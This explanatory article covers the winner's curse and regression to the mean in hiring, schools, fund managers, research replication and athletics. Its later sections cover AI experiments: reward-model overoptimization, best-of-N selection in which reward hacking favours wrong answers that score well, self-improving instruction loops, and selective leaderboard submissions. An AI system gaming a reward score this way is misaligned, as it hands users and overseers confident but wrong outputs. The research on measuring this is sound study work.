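If job performance rises linearly with GPA, a higher GPA cut-off always improves the average performance of the applicants who pass. Suppose the mean GPA is 3.2, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the correlation between GPA and job performance is 0.21. Applicants with a GPA of at least 3.0 then perform 0.09 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.32 for those with at least a 3.5 and 0.50 for those with at least a 3.8.

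With a GPA cut-off, the employer rejects many good people before learning anything else about them. Suppose it has 20 jobs for every 1,000 applicants, interviews everyone who passes the cut-off, and hires the 20 who do best in the interview. The interview again has a validity of 0.42 and is unrelated to GPA. The last two columns of the table give the new hires' average performance, in standard deviations above the average applicant, for two possible validities of GPA. The higher one, 0.35, could apply if the employer counted only job-relevant courses.

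| GPA cut-off | Interviews per 1,000 applicants | Share of the best tenth of performers who pass, if GPA validity is 0.21 | New hires' performance, if GPA validity is 0.21 | New hires' performance, if GPA validity is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 3.0 | 748 | 85% | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 3.2 | 500 | 65% | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3.5 | 159 | 26% | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| 3.8 | 23 | 5% | 0.59 | 0.93 |

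A moderate cut-off helps in both cases. With a validity of 0.21, a cut-off of 3.5 produces new hires of almost the same quality as no cut-off, with 84 per cent fewer interviews. That saving may be the best argument for screening by GPA, even though GPA is a weak predictor.

A cut-off of 3.8 does worse than no cut-off in both cases. Applicants with higher GPAs are still better on average, but only 23 meet the cut-off for 20 jobs, so the interview, which is the better measure, has little effect on who is hired. If GPA has a validity of 0.21, the employer could do better than any cut-off in the table by interviewing all 1,000 applicants and giving GPA half as much weight as the interview. The hires would then perform 1.14 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 1.07 for the best cut-off, but the employer would need twice as many interviews.

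## What happened when selected winners were measured again

The effect is easier to observe when someone selects cases for an extreme first score and then measures the same thing again. An employer who hires on GPA can't do this, because the people hired never repeat their degrees. If luck in the second measurement averages zero and is independent of luck in the first, the expected second score equals the expected true value. The students with a 3.8 in the earlier example had an expected true level of 3.65, so they should average 3.65 in a second degree.

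A researcher who knows the reliability of grades among all students can predict this fall. If the 3.8 students average the predicted 3.65 the second time, luck in the first score explains the whole fall. If they average 3.5, something else also lowered their grades. Perhaps they lost interest in the subject, or a prize for the first degree made them complacent.

A third measurement helps distinguish luck from real change. Selection inflates only the score used for selection, so if luck alone caused the first drop, the group should average 3.65 again. If the average falls further, the students themselves are probably changing.

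### Small schools at both ends of the table

In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began supporting smaller schools across the United States. By 2001 its grants to education projects totalled about $1.7 billion, and several other foundations and the federal Department of Education also backed small schools. One argument for small schools was that they were unusually common among the schools with the best results.

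In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) checked this argument against fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Of the 50 schools with the highest averages, six were among the smallest 3 per cent, four times as many as expected if size didn't matter. So were nine of the 50 schools with the lowest averages. Across all the schools, fifth-grade scores were almost unrelated to size. Small schools are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking for the same reason that short transcripts are.

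Wainer compared schools at one point in time, so his figures show that small schools' averages vary more, but not how far the top 50 later fell. In eleventh grade, pupils at larger schools did better on average, which he attributes to a wider curriculum and more specialist teachers. When a high school near Seattle with 1,800 students split into five, students complained that each new school had only one English teacher and one mathematics teacher. In October 2005 the Gates Foundation announced that it was moving away from converting large high schools into small ones. A list of top schools is not good evidence that small schools are better, though the test scores don't prove that they are worse.

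North Carolina paid bonuses to the schools whose results improved most over a year. According to the economist Alex Tabarrok's figures, quoted in Gelman (2005), schools in the smallest tenth won the highest honours 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for schools in the largest tenth. The worst performers also came from the smallest tenth.

Rewarding gains makes the problem worse, because a gain contains the luck of two years. Suppose a school's true quality never changes and each year's luck is independent and equally variable. If its average rises by 10 points, about 5 of them come from bad luck last year and 5 from good luck this year. The good luck will probably not recur, so the average should fall by about 5 points next year. The schools whose scores fell most this year are therefore more likely to post next year's biggest gains than the schools whose scores rose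 most.

### Investment managers hired after good years

Pension funds and endowments, known as plan sponsors, hire outside investment managers to invest much of their money. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) followed the hiring and firing decisions of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but these managers did not beat it after they were hired. LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from a 2006 draft of the study, which covered 8,204 hirings.

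Comparing managers with the market does not show how other managers did. In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023) therefore compared the managers in 5,245 American hiring decisions with others who offered the same kind of investment in the same year. InvestmentNews' *Employers hungry for returns when updating 401(k) menus* reports a similar comparison for 401(k) plans, the workplace retirement accounts where employees choose from a menu of funds.

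| Managers or funds | Compared with | Return gap before | Return gap after | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired for US shares, 1994–2003 | The market | +12.0% | +0.7% | 6% |
| Hired for international shares, 1994–2003 | The market | +15.5% | +9.8% | 63% |
| Hired by US sponsors, 2002–2017 | Similar managers not hired | +3.71% | −0.93% | None |
| Added to 401(k) menus | Random similar funds | +1.34% a year | +0.44% a year | 33% |
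| Dropped from 401(k) menus | Random similar funds | −1.43% a year | +0.17% a year | None |

The first three rows give cumulative returns over three years. The last column would equal the shrinkage factor if the average candidate matched the comparison and only luck had changed. In that case, almost all of the earlier success with US shares was luck. The international managers kept much more of their lead, which could reflect skill, or could mean that most international managers, hired or not, beat the benchmark in those years.

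Luck alone can explain a group's return to the average, but not a fall below it. The managers in the third row did fall below it, and those chosen by public pension funds account for the whole shortfall. They trailed the alternatives by 1.17 per cent over three years, while the difference for other sponsors' managers was indistinguishable from zero. Goyal and colleagues note that public funds have well-documented governance problems, and doubt that the managers received too much new money to invest well, since a typical contract was only 0.1 per cent of what the manager already handled.

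These sponsors were about 29 per cent more likely to hire a manager at the 75th percentile of past performance than one at the 25th, and a personal connection to the sponsor raised a manager's chance of being hired by about 18 per cent. The poor results therefore reflect everything that influenced the sponsors' choices, not only past returns, and don't show that the managers with the best past returns were the worst choices.

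Goyal and Wahal found that sponsors who replaced a manager would have earned about the same by keeping the old one. Switching costs perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, according to LeCompte, so a sponsor who acts on a ranking that contains almost no information can lose money even if the new manager is no worse than the old one.

### Published findings and product tests

Scientific journals also select for high scores, because they prefer studies that find an effect. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments and reported the results in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97 per cent had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. Only 36 per cent of the repeats did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from about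 0.40 to 0.20.

Selection can produce a fall of this size without any misconduct. An estimate usually has to be at least about twice its typical error to count as significant. If the true effect is only as large as the typical error, about 17 per cent of studies will reach significance, and their estimates will average 2.5 times the true effect. If the true effect is three times the typical error, 85 per cent of studies will reach significance, and their estimates will be only 9 per cent too high on average.

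The fall in the psychology experiments may have other causes too. Some researchers try several analyses and report the one that works, which adds a second round of selection. An effect may also be weaker among the participants in the repeat. The average fall doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Companies make a similar selection when they test new features on randomly chosen users and launch the ones with significant gains. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) developed a way to estimate the resulting bias in the total effect of launched features, a problem they encountered in their work at Airbnb.

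Suppose a company tests 1,000 features whose true effects on sales average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, and each test's error also has a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent. About 83 features show a significant gain. Their measured gains add up to 21.6 per cent, but their true gains add up to only 10.8 per cent. With four times as many users in each test, about 190 features would qualify, with a measured total of 30.4 per cent and a true total of 24.3 per cent. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, also finds that this bias falls as tests become better at detecting real effects.

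According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited number of users. It is worst when real effects are small compared with the noise, as they usually are in online experiments.

The company in the example was still right to launch every feature that passed, but its forecast was too high. To check the forecast, it could keep a random group of users on the old version for several months while everyone else gets all the new features. The difference in sales between the two groups would measure the features' combined effect. That effect could fall short of the forecast for reasons besides luck, such as two features doing the same job or users tiring of a novelty.

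A second measurement is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine systems that assign refugees to cities using predictions of their job prospects. Published studies had estimated that such systems would raise employment by 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues built artificial data in which no system could do better than random placement, and a standard evaluation method still showed gains of about 60 per cent.

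The method uses a predictive model to estimate how refugees would have fared in cities where they never lived. A system that picks the city with the best prediction tends to favor cities where the model overestimates outcomes, and evaluating the choice with the same model repeats the error. Training a second model on separate data may not solve this, because both models can make the same systematic mistakes. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported benefits from such data-driven decisions, all but two used methods of this kind. The refugee systems may still be useful. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams that developed the systems produced estimates that don't need a predictive model, to establish the gains more rigorously.

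### Young champions and adult champions

Years often pass between the first measurement and the second, and people change in the meantime. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 leading adult athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players and concluded that top young performers and top adult performers are mostly different people.

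In sport, 82 per cent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72 per cent of international adult athletes had not done so as juniors. So for every 100 international juniors, 18 become international adults, alongside about 46 others who were not international juniors. Of these roughly 146 people, only 18, or 12 per cent, reached international level at both ages. The review's figure of nearly 90 per cent different people comes from this calculation, and it reports similar figures for the world's top ten chess players.

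Early success is still a very strong predictor of adult success. Güllich and colleagues also report that international juniors had 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching international adult competition. Both findings can be true because more than 99 per cent of young athletes are not international juniors, so even a small success rate among them produces most of the adult stars.

Ordinary regression to the mean can produce this pattern. If early and adult performance were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, about 19 per cent of the top 1 per cent of youngsters would be in the top 1 per cent as adults. Of all the people in either group, about 90 per cent would again be in only one. Yet a youngster in the top group would be more than 20 times as likely as any other youngster to reach the top 1 per cent as an adult. An academy with one free place should still prefer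 the international junior to a teenager chosen at random. It would lose more by refusing to consider later developers.

The review's second claim is harder to explain this way. It finds that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had performed worse when young than those who ended up just below it. For example, chess players who ranked in the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those of players ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 were 62 points lower. The chess comparison has only 15 players in the first group and nine in the second, but the review finds a difference in the same direction among 928 athletes and among Nobel laureates compared with unsuccessful nominees.

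Güllich and colleagues considered whether range restriction or regression to the mean could explain their findings. They concluded that neither could explain a negative relationship, or the finding that some kinds of practice have opposite effects on junior and adult success. They are right about range restriction.

Critics reply that another kind of selection can reverse a positive correlation. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, but that looking only at elites makes the correlation negative. Nivard calls the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". This is collider bias, which can also make grades look useless among employees.

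The objection depends on how people enter the elite. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 in the population. If a researcher studies the top 1 per cent by adult performance alone, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.18 but stays positive. If the group is instead selected equally on early and adult performance, the correlation becomes about −0.55. Downey, in *Berkson Goes to College*, describes the same reversal at elite universities, where admission depends partly on several test scores. Students there who are above average on one test tend to be below average on another.

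The review grouped athletes by their adult results, which on its own would not reverse the correlation in this simple model. But sports academies and national squads give early stars extra coaching and support, so early success may help some athletes reach or stay just below world level. In that case Nivard's argument could apply. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* finds, in simulations and in data from chess and athletics, that selection can weaken or reverse early predictors. The size of the effect depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. To settle this, researchers would need to follow everyone who started, including those who gave up.

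### Flight instructors and the regression fallacy

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told flight instructors in the Israeli air force that praise works better than punishment. One instructor objected that cadets he praised for a good manoeuvre usually did worse the next time, while cadets he shouted at after a bad one usually did better. His observation was correct, but it did not show that praise harms or that shouting helps.

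Suppose the correlation between each cadet's successive landings is 0.4 across a group of cadets. A cadet whose landing is two standard deviations better than average can expect the next to be only 0.8 standard deviations better. It will be worse than the first about 90 per cent of the time, even if the instructor says nothing. After an equally bad landing, the next will be better about 90 per cent of the time. An instructor who praises the best landings and criticises the worst will therefore see apparent proof that criticism works.

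Kahneman demonstrated regression to the mean by having each officer throw two coins at a target behind his back, without telling him where the first one had landed. Most of those who did best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst improved.

Inventing a cause for such a change is called the regression fallacy. It can also lead people to believe that a whole group is converging. Wainer cites Horace Secrist's book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, which treated the return of firms towards the average as an economic process. Such a claim can be tested by reversing the comparison, as Galton did with heights. If the firms that are best at the end were closer to average at the start, and the overall spread is unchanged, the firms have changed places without becoming more alike.

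People can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real effect as regression. A council that installs speed cameras on roads that have just had an unusually bad year should expect fewer accidents there the next year, with or without cameras. The cameras may still prevent some accidents, but just comparing the number before and after can't show how many.

The fall in a winner's second score can have up to three causes. Some of the first score may have been luck, the winner may have changed, and being chosen may have had its own effect, as when a fund manager suddenly has much more money to invest. Isolating the effect of being chosen requires comparing winners with candidates who scored equally well but were not chosen. Luck and ordinary change should affect both groups in the same way, so any difference between their second scores comes from being chosen. Comparing winners with the average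 candidate does not separate the three causes, because the average candidate's first score contained less good luck.

Even this comparison can fail if the person choosing knew something the scores did not show. An employer testing whether promotion makes its best salespeople complacent could avoid the problem by promoting a randomly chosen half of those with equally good records and comparing both halves' sales a year later.

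## Experiments with AI systems that select by a noisy score

Researchers who study language models can generate thousands of answers to one question, rank them by a score, and then apply a better measure to all of them, including those that ranked low. They can also repeat the selection on the same answers with different cut-offs. An employer can't rehire from the same pool in this way, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so researchers set the selection pressure exactly by choosing N.

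The better measure stands in for true value. Depending on the experiment, it is a larger scoring model, an answer key, or a few hundred test questions that weren't used in the selection.

Some errors in these experiments come from luck, as when a 16-question test happens to suit a system. Others are systematic and would recur in a second measurement. For example, an automated judge that gives too much credit for length will overrate the same long answer every time.

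### Reward models under strong selection

A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give any new answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. Developers use this score to choose among a system's answers, or to train the system to produce answers that score higher.

In an early experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model, a neural network with 6 billion adjustable parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the answers they had selected. The gold model's choices always matched its own scores, so the training data contained no random mistakes, and the proxies'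 errors came from what they had failed to learn.

If a proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normal error, the winner's expected gold score would follow the same shrinkage formula as a student's true level. It would be lower than the proxy score suggested, but it would never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction, but in their experiments the gold score rose at first and later fell. Either the errors had some other distribution or another mechanism caused the fall.

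For best-of-N, this formula fitted the average gold score of the winners, with a random answer counting as zero:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The distance d measures how far selection moves the answers from a random pick. It is 0 for one answer, 1.9 for 100 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

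Normal, independent error would give an almost straight line, with β close to zero, because the expected maximum of N normal draws stays between 1.30 and 1.35 times d for any N from 10 to 60,000. The α term can therefore include the ordinary regressional effect, while β describes an additional loss. That loss was smaller for larger proxy models, and it builds up slowly. If choosing from 100 answers gave the best result, the formula implies that the winner would not fall to the level of a random answer until there were about 5 million to choose from.

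Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping. Strong selection then favors answers that are far too long.

Heavy-tailed errors could also make the gold score rise and then fall, even if they were independent of it. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three samples. In the third, the larger model's scores for random text included an outlier and were compatible with either light or heavy tails.

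Samples of this size can easily miss rare faults. If a fault greatly inflated one score in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85 per cent chance of missing it, but 45 per cent of pools of 60,000 answers would contain it. Kwa and colleagues also had no better measure to compare the scores with, so they measured the scores rather than their errors, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

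They think the gold score declined because error and true value were dependent, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline. They acknowledge that the earlier reward models, which they did not test, may have had heavier tails. Dependence fits with extremal Goodhart. For example, padding an answer to an absurd length gives it both a large positive error and a low true value.

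### When more answers make a wrong one more likely to win

An answer key can replace the gold model for mathematical problems. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of the two groups largely decide the contest when there are few answers, but the spreads matter more when there are many, because the maximum of a large group lies several standard deviations above its average.

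If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, accuracy can change with N in four ways:

| Group with the higher average score | Group with the larger spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
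| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins in the long run.

The third row is the dangerous case, because a developer who tests only small values of N will see accuracy improve. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and their scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

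| Number of answers | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 3,000 | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% |

An answer with a score of 3.6 has an 88 per cent chance of being right, but one with a score of 7 has only a 23 per cent chance, so the developer should choose the answer that scored 3.6. The same kind of reversal occurred with the salespeople in the copying towns. In both cases, extreme scores come mostly from the group whose scores vary most.

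Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up by setting the approximate maximum scores of the two groups equal. Writing μ for a group's average and σ for its standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong, they get

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

In the example, N* is about 3,000. This is only a rough guide, since accuracy peaks at around 30 answers and the winner is still usually correct with 3,000. N* is also extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, N* would be about 79 trillion.

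The researchers tested the theory on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. Most of the problems were mathematical, and the rest came from programming contests. In about 71 per cent of cases, right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores varied more, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually decline.

Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising over the tested range. With one reward model, it went from 33 per cent with 32 answers to 39 per cent with 8,192. But in the cases with reward hacking, where selection finds answers that score well without being right, accuracy fell from 16 to 5 per cent over the same range. In many of the other cases, accuracy may start to fall only beyond 8,192 answers.

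Yano and colleagues also tried to stop sampling before the decline, using an estimate of N* based only on the scores. With the same reward model and a limit of 8,192 answers, this raised accuracy in the reward-hacking subset from 5 to 9 per cent. Overall accuracy stayed at 39 per cent, and the system generated 28 per cent fewer answers. The method needs a reward model that is already fairly good, because it assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score is the right one. This was true in about 89 per cent of cases.

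### Systems that keep their luckiest changes

Some AI systems try to improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, testing the new version on a small set of questions, and keeping it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026) studied how much of the resulting progress is real in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had language models rewrite their instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the best-scoring one replaced the current version if it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured real progress on 600 held-out questions, which the system never used for selection.

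They describe the contest among the four versions with the breeder's equation, which predicts how far a trait will change when a farmer breeds only from selected animals:

R = h²S

S is how far the selected parents exceed their generation's average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritable share. If the parents are 10 kilograms heavier than average and h² is 0.3, their offspring should be about 3 kilograms heavier. For rewritten instructions, S is the winner's measured advantage over the average new version, R is its real advantage, and h² is the shrinkage factor. With 16 test questions, the real advantage was between 1 and 51 per cent of the measured one, depending on the model and task.

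The system also has to decide whether the winner should replace the current version. If the current version scored low by chance on the 16 questions, all four rewrites look better by comparison than they are. This shared error doesn't affect which rewrite wins, but it can make the system replace good instructions with worse ones.

Most rewrites made the instructions worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current version. Accepting every measured gain can then do harm. Suppose rewrites change accuracy by −5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the system tests them one at a time with a typical error of 8 points. About 30 per cent of the rewrites will show a gain. Their measured gains will average 6 points, but they will actually lower accuracy by 1.9 points on average.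 With 16 times as many test questions, the typical error falls to 2 points, and the rewrites that show a gain actually raise accuracy by 1.8 points on average.

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, with the hypotheses and design fixed in advance. The final version's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. More questions also led to better choices in sorting questions by type, where the real gain rose from about 14 to 24 points for the smaller model and from 14 to 20 for the larger one. The gain did not clearly rise in mathematics.

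The overstatement is easiest to see when the starting instructions are already good. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two such cases. A newer model started with instructions from one of its own earlier runs, and GEPA, a published program that searches for better instructions, started from its own best result.

| System and task | Measured gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Measured gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
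|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewriting its instructions, question types | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Model rewriting its instructions, bank queries | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

These are averages over only a few runs, so small differences between the real gains may be noise. The gap between measured and real gains with 16 questions is much larger than those differences.

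GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 questions, perhaps because longer tests leave less of the budget for trying new versions. In another fixed-budget experiment, a search that tested each version on 16 questions tried 91 versions, while one that used 256 questions tried only nine. Their real gains on the question-type task were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. A search can find as good a version with many rough measurements as with a few precise ones, but only the precise ones realistically predict how good it is.

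Stricter acceptance rules did not improve accuracy in Hu and Tang's tests. In the example with 16 questions, a system that knew the averages and spreads would accept only measured gains above 12.8 points, since smaller ones imply an expected loss. Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, using averages and spreads from earlier runs. On average, the final instructions were 2.1 points less accurate than with the simple rule of accepting any measured gain, although this difference could be chance. Choosing the winner on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which could also be chance. Requiring a statistically significant gain lowered accuracy by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models on question types, where there were large real gains to miss.

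The simple rule may have done well because the system reused its test questions. After a lucky version wins, its successors must beat its inflated score on the same 16 questions, so the rule becomes stricter without anyone changing it. Later winners' scores did exaggerate their gains less than a model with fresh questions predicted, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

Testing the first and latest versions on 64 new questions removed the average overstatement from the reported progress. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. The experiments covered only changes to instructions, written by models with at most 27 billion parameters. Systems that rewrite their own code may behave differently.

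### Publishing the best of many leaderboard entries

Selection can also distort comparisons between companies. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. Companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4.

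The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck contributes to a rating. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and that a difference of this size was ordinary noise. That is right, but a company that can choose between the two ratings benefits from this noise.

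If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, each rating has a typical error of about 11 points. The highest rating among 27 identical copies would then be about 22 points too high on average. A rival model that is truly 10 points better but is entered only once would rank below the highest-rated copy roughly 80 per cent of the time, so someone who picked the higher-rated model would usually choose the worse one. This would happen even though the two ratings are equally precise, because one of them was selected as the highest of 27.

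The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report that their simulation gave a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but elsewhere they give about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and put the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That estimate implies a typical error of about 5 points per rating, so more votes could explain why it is lower than the 22 points for identical copies. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models on it.

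The variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. In another test, two versions of a larger Cohere model received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097. The operators argue that helping companies find their best model is a proper use of the leaderboard. Choosing the top-rated variant is sensible for the company, but the variant's rating misleads people who compare it with that of a model entered only once.

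New votes reduce the inflation because they are a second measurement. Pooling them with an equal number of old votes would remove only about half of it, while a rating based on new votes alone would remove all of it. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, still lets companies test several private variants and withdraw them. It now marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its public release.

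New votes don't correct a model's score if voters consistently overrate some of its qualities. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's listed Llama 4 variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the customization made answers more appealing without making them more useful, new voters would prefer them too. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test that resembles the leaderboard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test uses an automated judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

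## How to correct for the error, and how well the corrections work

An employer might correct GPAs to forecast how good the new hire will be, or to choose a better one. Many corrections help only with the forecast. Subtracting 0.2 from every GPA, for example, may make the forecast more accurate, but it can't change who gets the job. To choose better, the employer needs some information about whose GPA is likely to contain the larger error.

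### Choosing by posterior mean

The standard remedy is a general form of shrinkage. Before seeing any scores, the chooser assigns the true values a probability distribution, called the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the scores to give each option a posterior mean, its expected true value given the scores. If true values and errors are normal and independent, the posterior mean is the familiar μ + k(u − μ).

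If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean achieves both aims. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Write mᵢ for the posterior mean of option i, and let w be the option with the highest one. Once the scores are known, w and its posterior mean no longer vary, so

E[V_w − m_w | scores] = m_w − m_w = 0

The winner is therefore as good as forecast, on average. Now let j be the option that some other rule would pick from the same scores, such as the one with the highest raw score. Then

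E[V_w] − E[V_j] = E[m_w − m_j] ≥ 0

because no option has a higher posterior mean than w. Switching to posterior means can't lower the expected true value of the choice, and it raises it if the other rule sometimes picks an option with a lower posterior mean. With equally precise GPAs and normal errors, only the forecast improves, but with transcripts of different lengths, the choice can improve too.

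### What the correction needs to know

The proof requires the prior to match the actual distribution of true values. In the earlier example of ten applicants, ability and error each have a variance of 1, so the right shrinkage factor is 0.5. An employer who thinks ability has a variance of 3 will use a factor of 0.75 and forecast 1.63 for a winner whose expected ability is 1.09. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people tend to choose priors that are too wide, to reflect their ignorance, so some of the overestimate usually remains.

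This employer still hires the right person, but a wrong prior can also lead to a worse choice if some options are measured more precisely than others. In titotal's simulation of 15 well-measured and 15 poorly measured charity programmes, the true values had a standard deviation of 100. The table, calculated from the simulation's assumptions, shows roughly how many lives an evaluator would save under different beliefs about that spread.

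| Believed standard deviation of true values | Factor for well-measured programmes | Factor for poorly measured programmes | Lives saved per million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 130 |
| 100 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 157 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 155 |

Underestimating the spread is much safer here than overestimating it, because an evaluator who underestimates it nearly always picks a well-measured programme, which is usually the right choice.

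In principle, an evaluator can estimate the spread by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the scores, but this works well only with many options. If ability and error each have a variance of 1, the estimated variance of ability is typically off by about 0.09 with 1,000 options. With ten, it is typically off by 0.94, so the estimate could easily come out near zero or near 2. The evaluator also needs to know the variance of the errors. titotal points out that the ideal source would be a record of past forecasts and actual results, but that such records mostly exist where uncertainty is already low.

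The correction goes too far if it treats shared errors as independent. Suppose half of the error variance in the ten-applicant example came from an error common to all the applicants. That error would not help anyone win, so the winner's expected ability would be 1.26, but an employer who treated all the errors as independent would forecast 0.94.

An exact posterior mean may also be impossible to compute. Someone comparing complicated plans would have to consider every way the world might be and how each would affect every estimate. And the calculation can't account for possibilities the prior leaves out. In the faulty-file example, an employer who had never thought of clerical mistakes would take a score of 5 to mean an ability of 5, even though the average ability at that score is −0.96.

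### Whether a guessed prior is better than none

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that Bayesian correction is often unworkable for charities. It calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't have, in this case a well-founded prior. The post accepts that the correction may work very well for an organisation with long records of forecasts and measured results. Most charitable programmes have no such records, and new causes can't have any.

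People can still invent a prior, but the post's author doubts that this helps. The author tries to guess the chance that somebody will build a working computer emulation of a human brain within the author's lifetime. The first guess is 1 in 10,000, the second is 1 in 100, and the compromise is 1 in 1,000. A hundredfold difference could easily decide which cause comes first in a ranking, and a ranking built from many such guesses will favour causes for which the guesses happened to be too high.

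GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed using intuition as the prior, because a formula would leave out much of what a person knows. Coverage Critic replies that anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula. It argues that someone who can't is using ordinary judgement, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more reliable than it is. The post recommends comparing several kinds of model and favouring programmes whose results people can observe.

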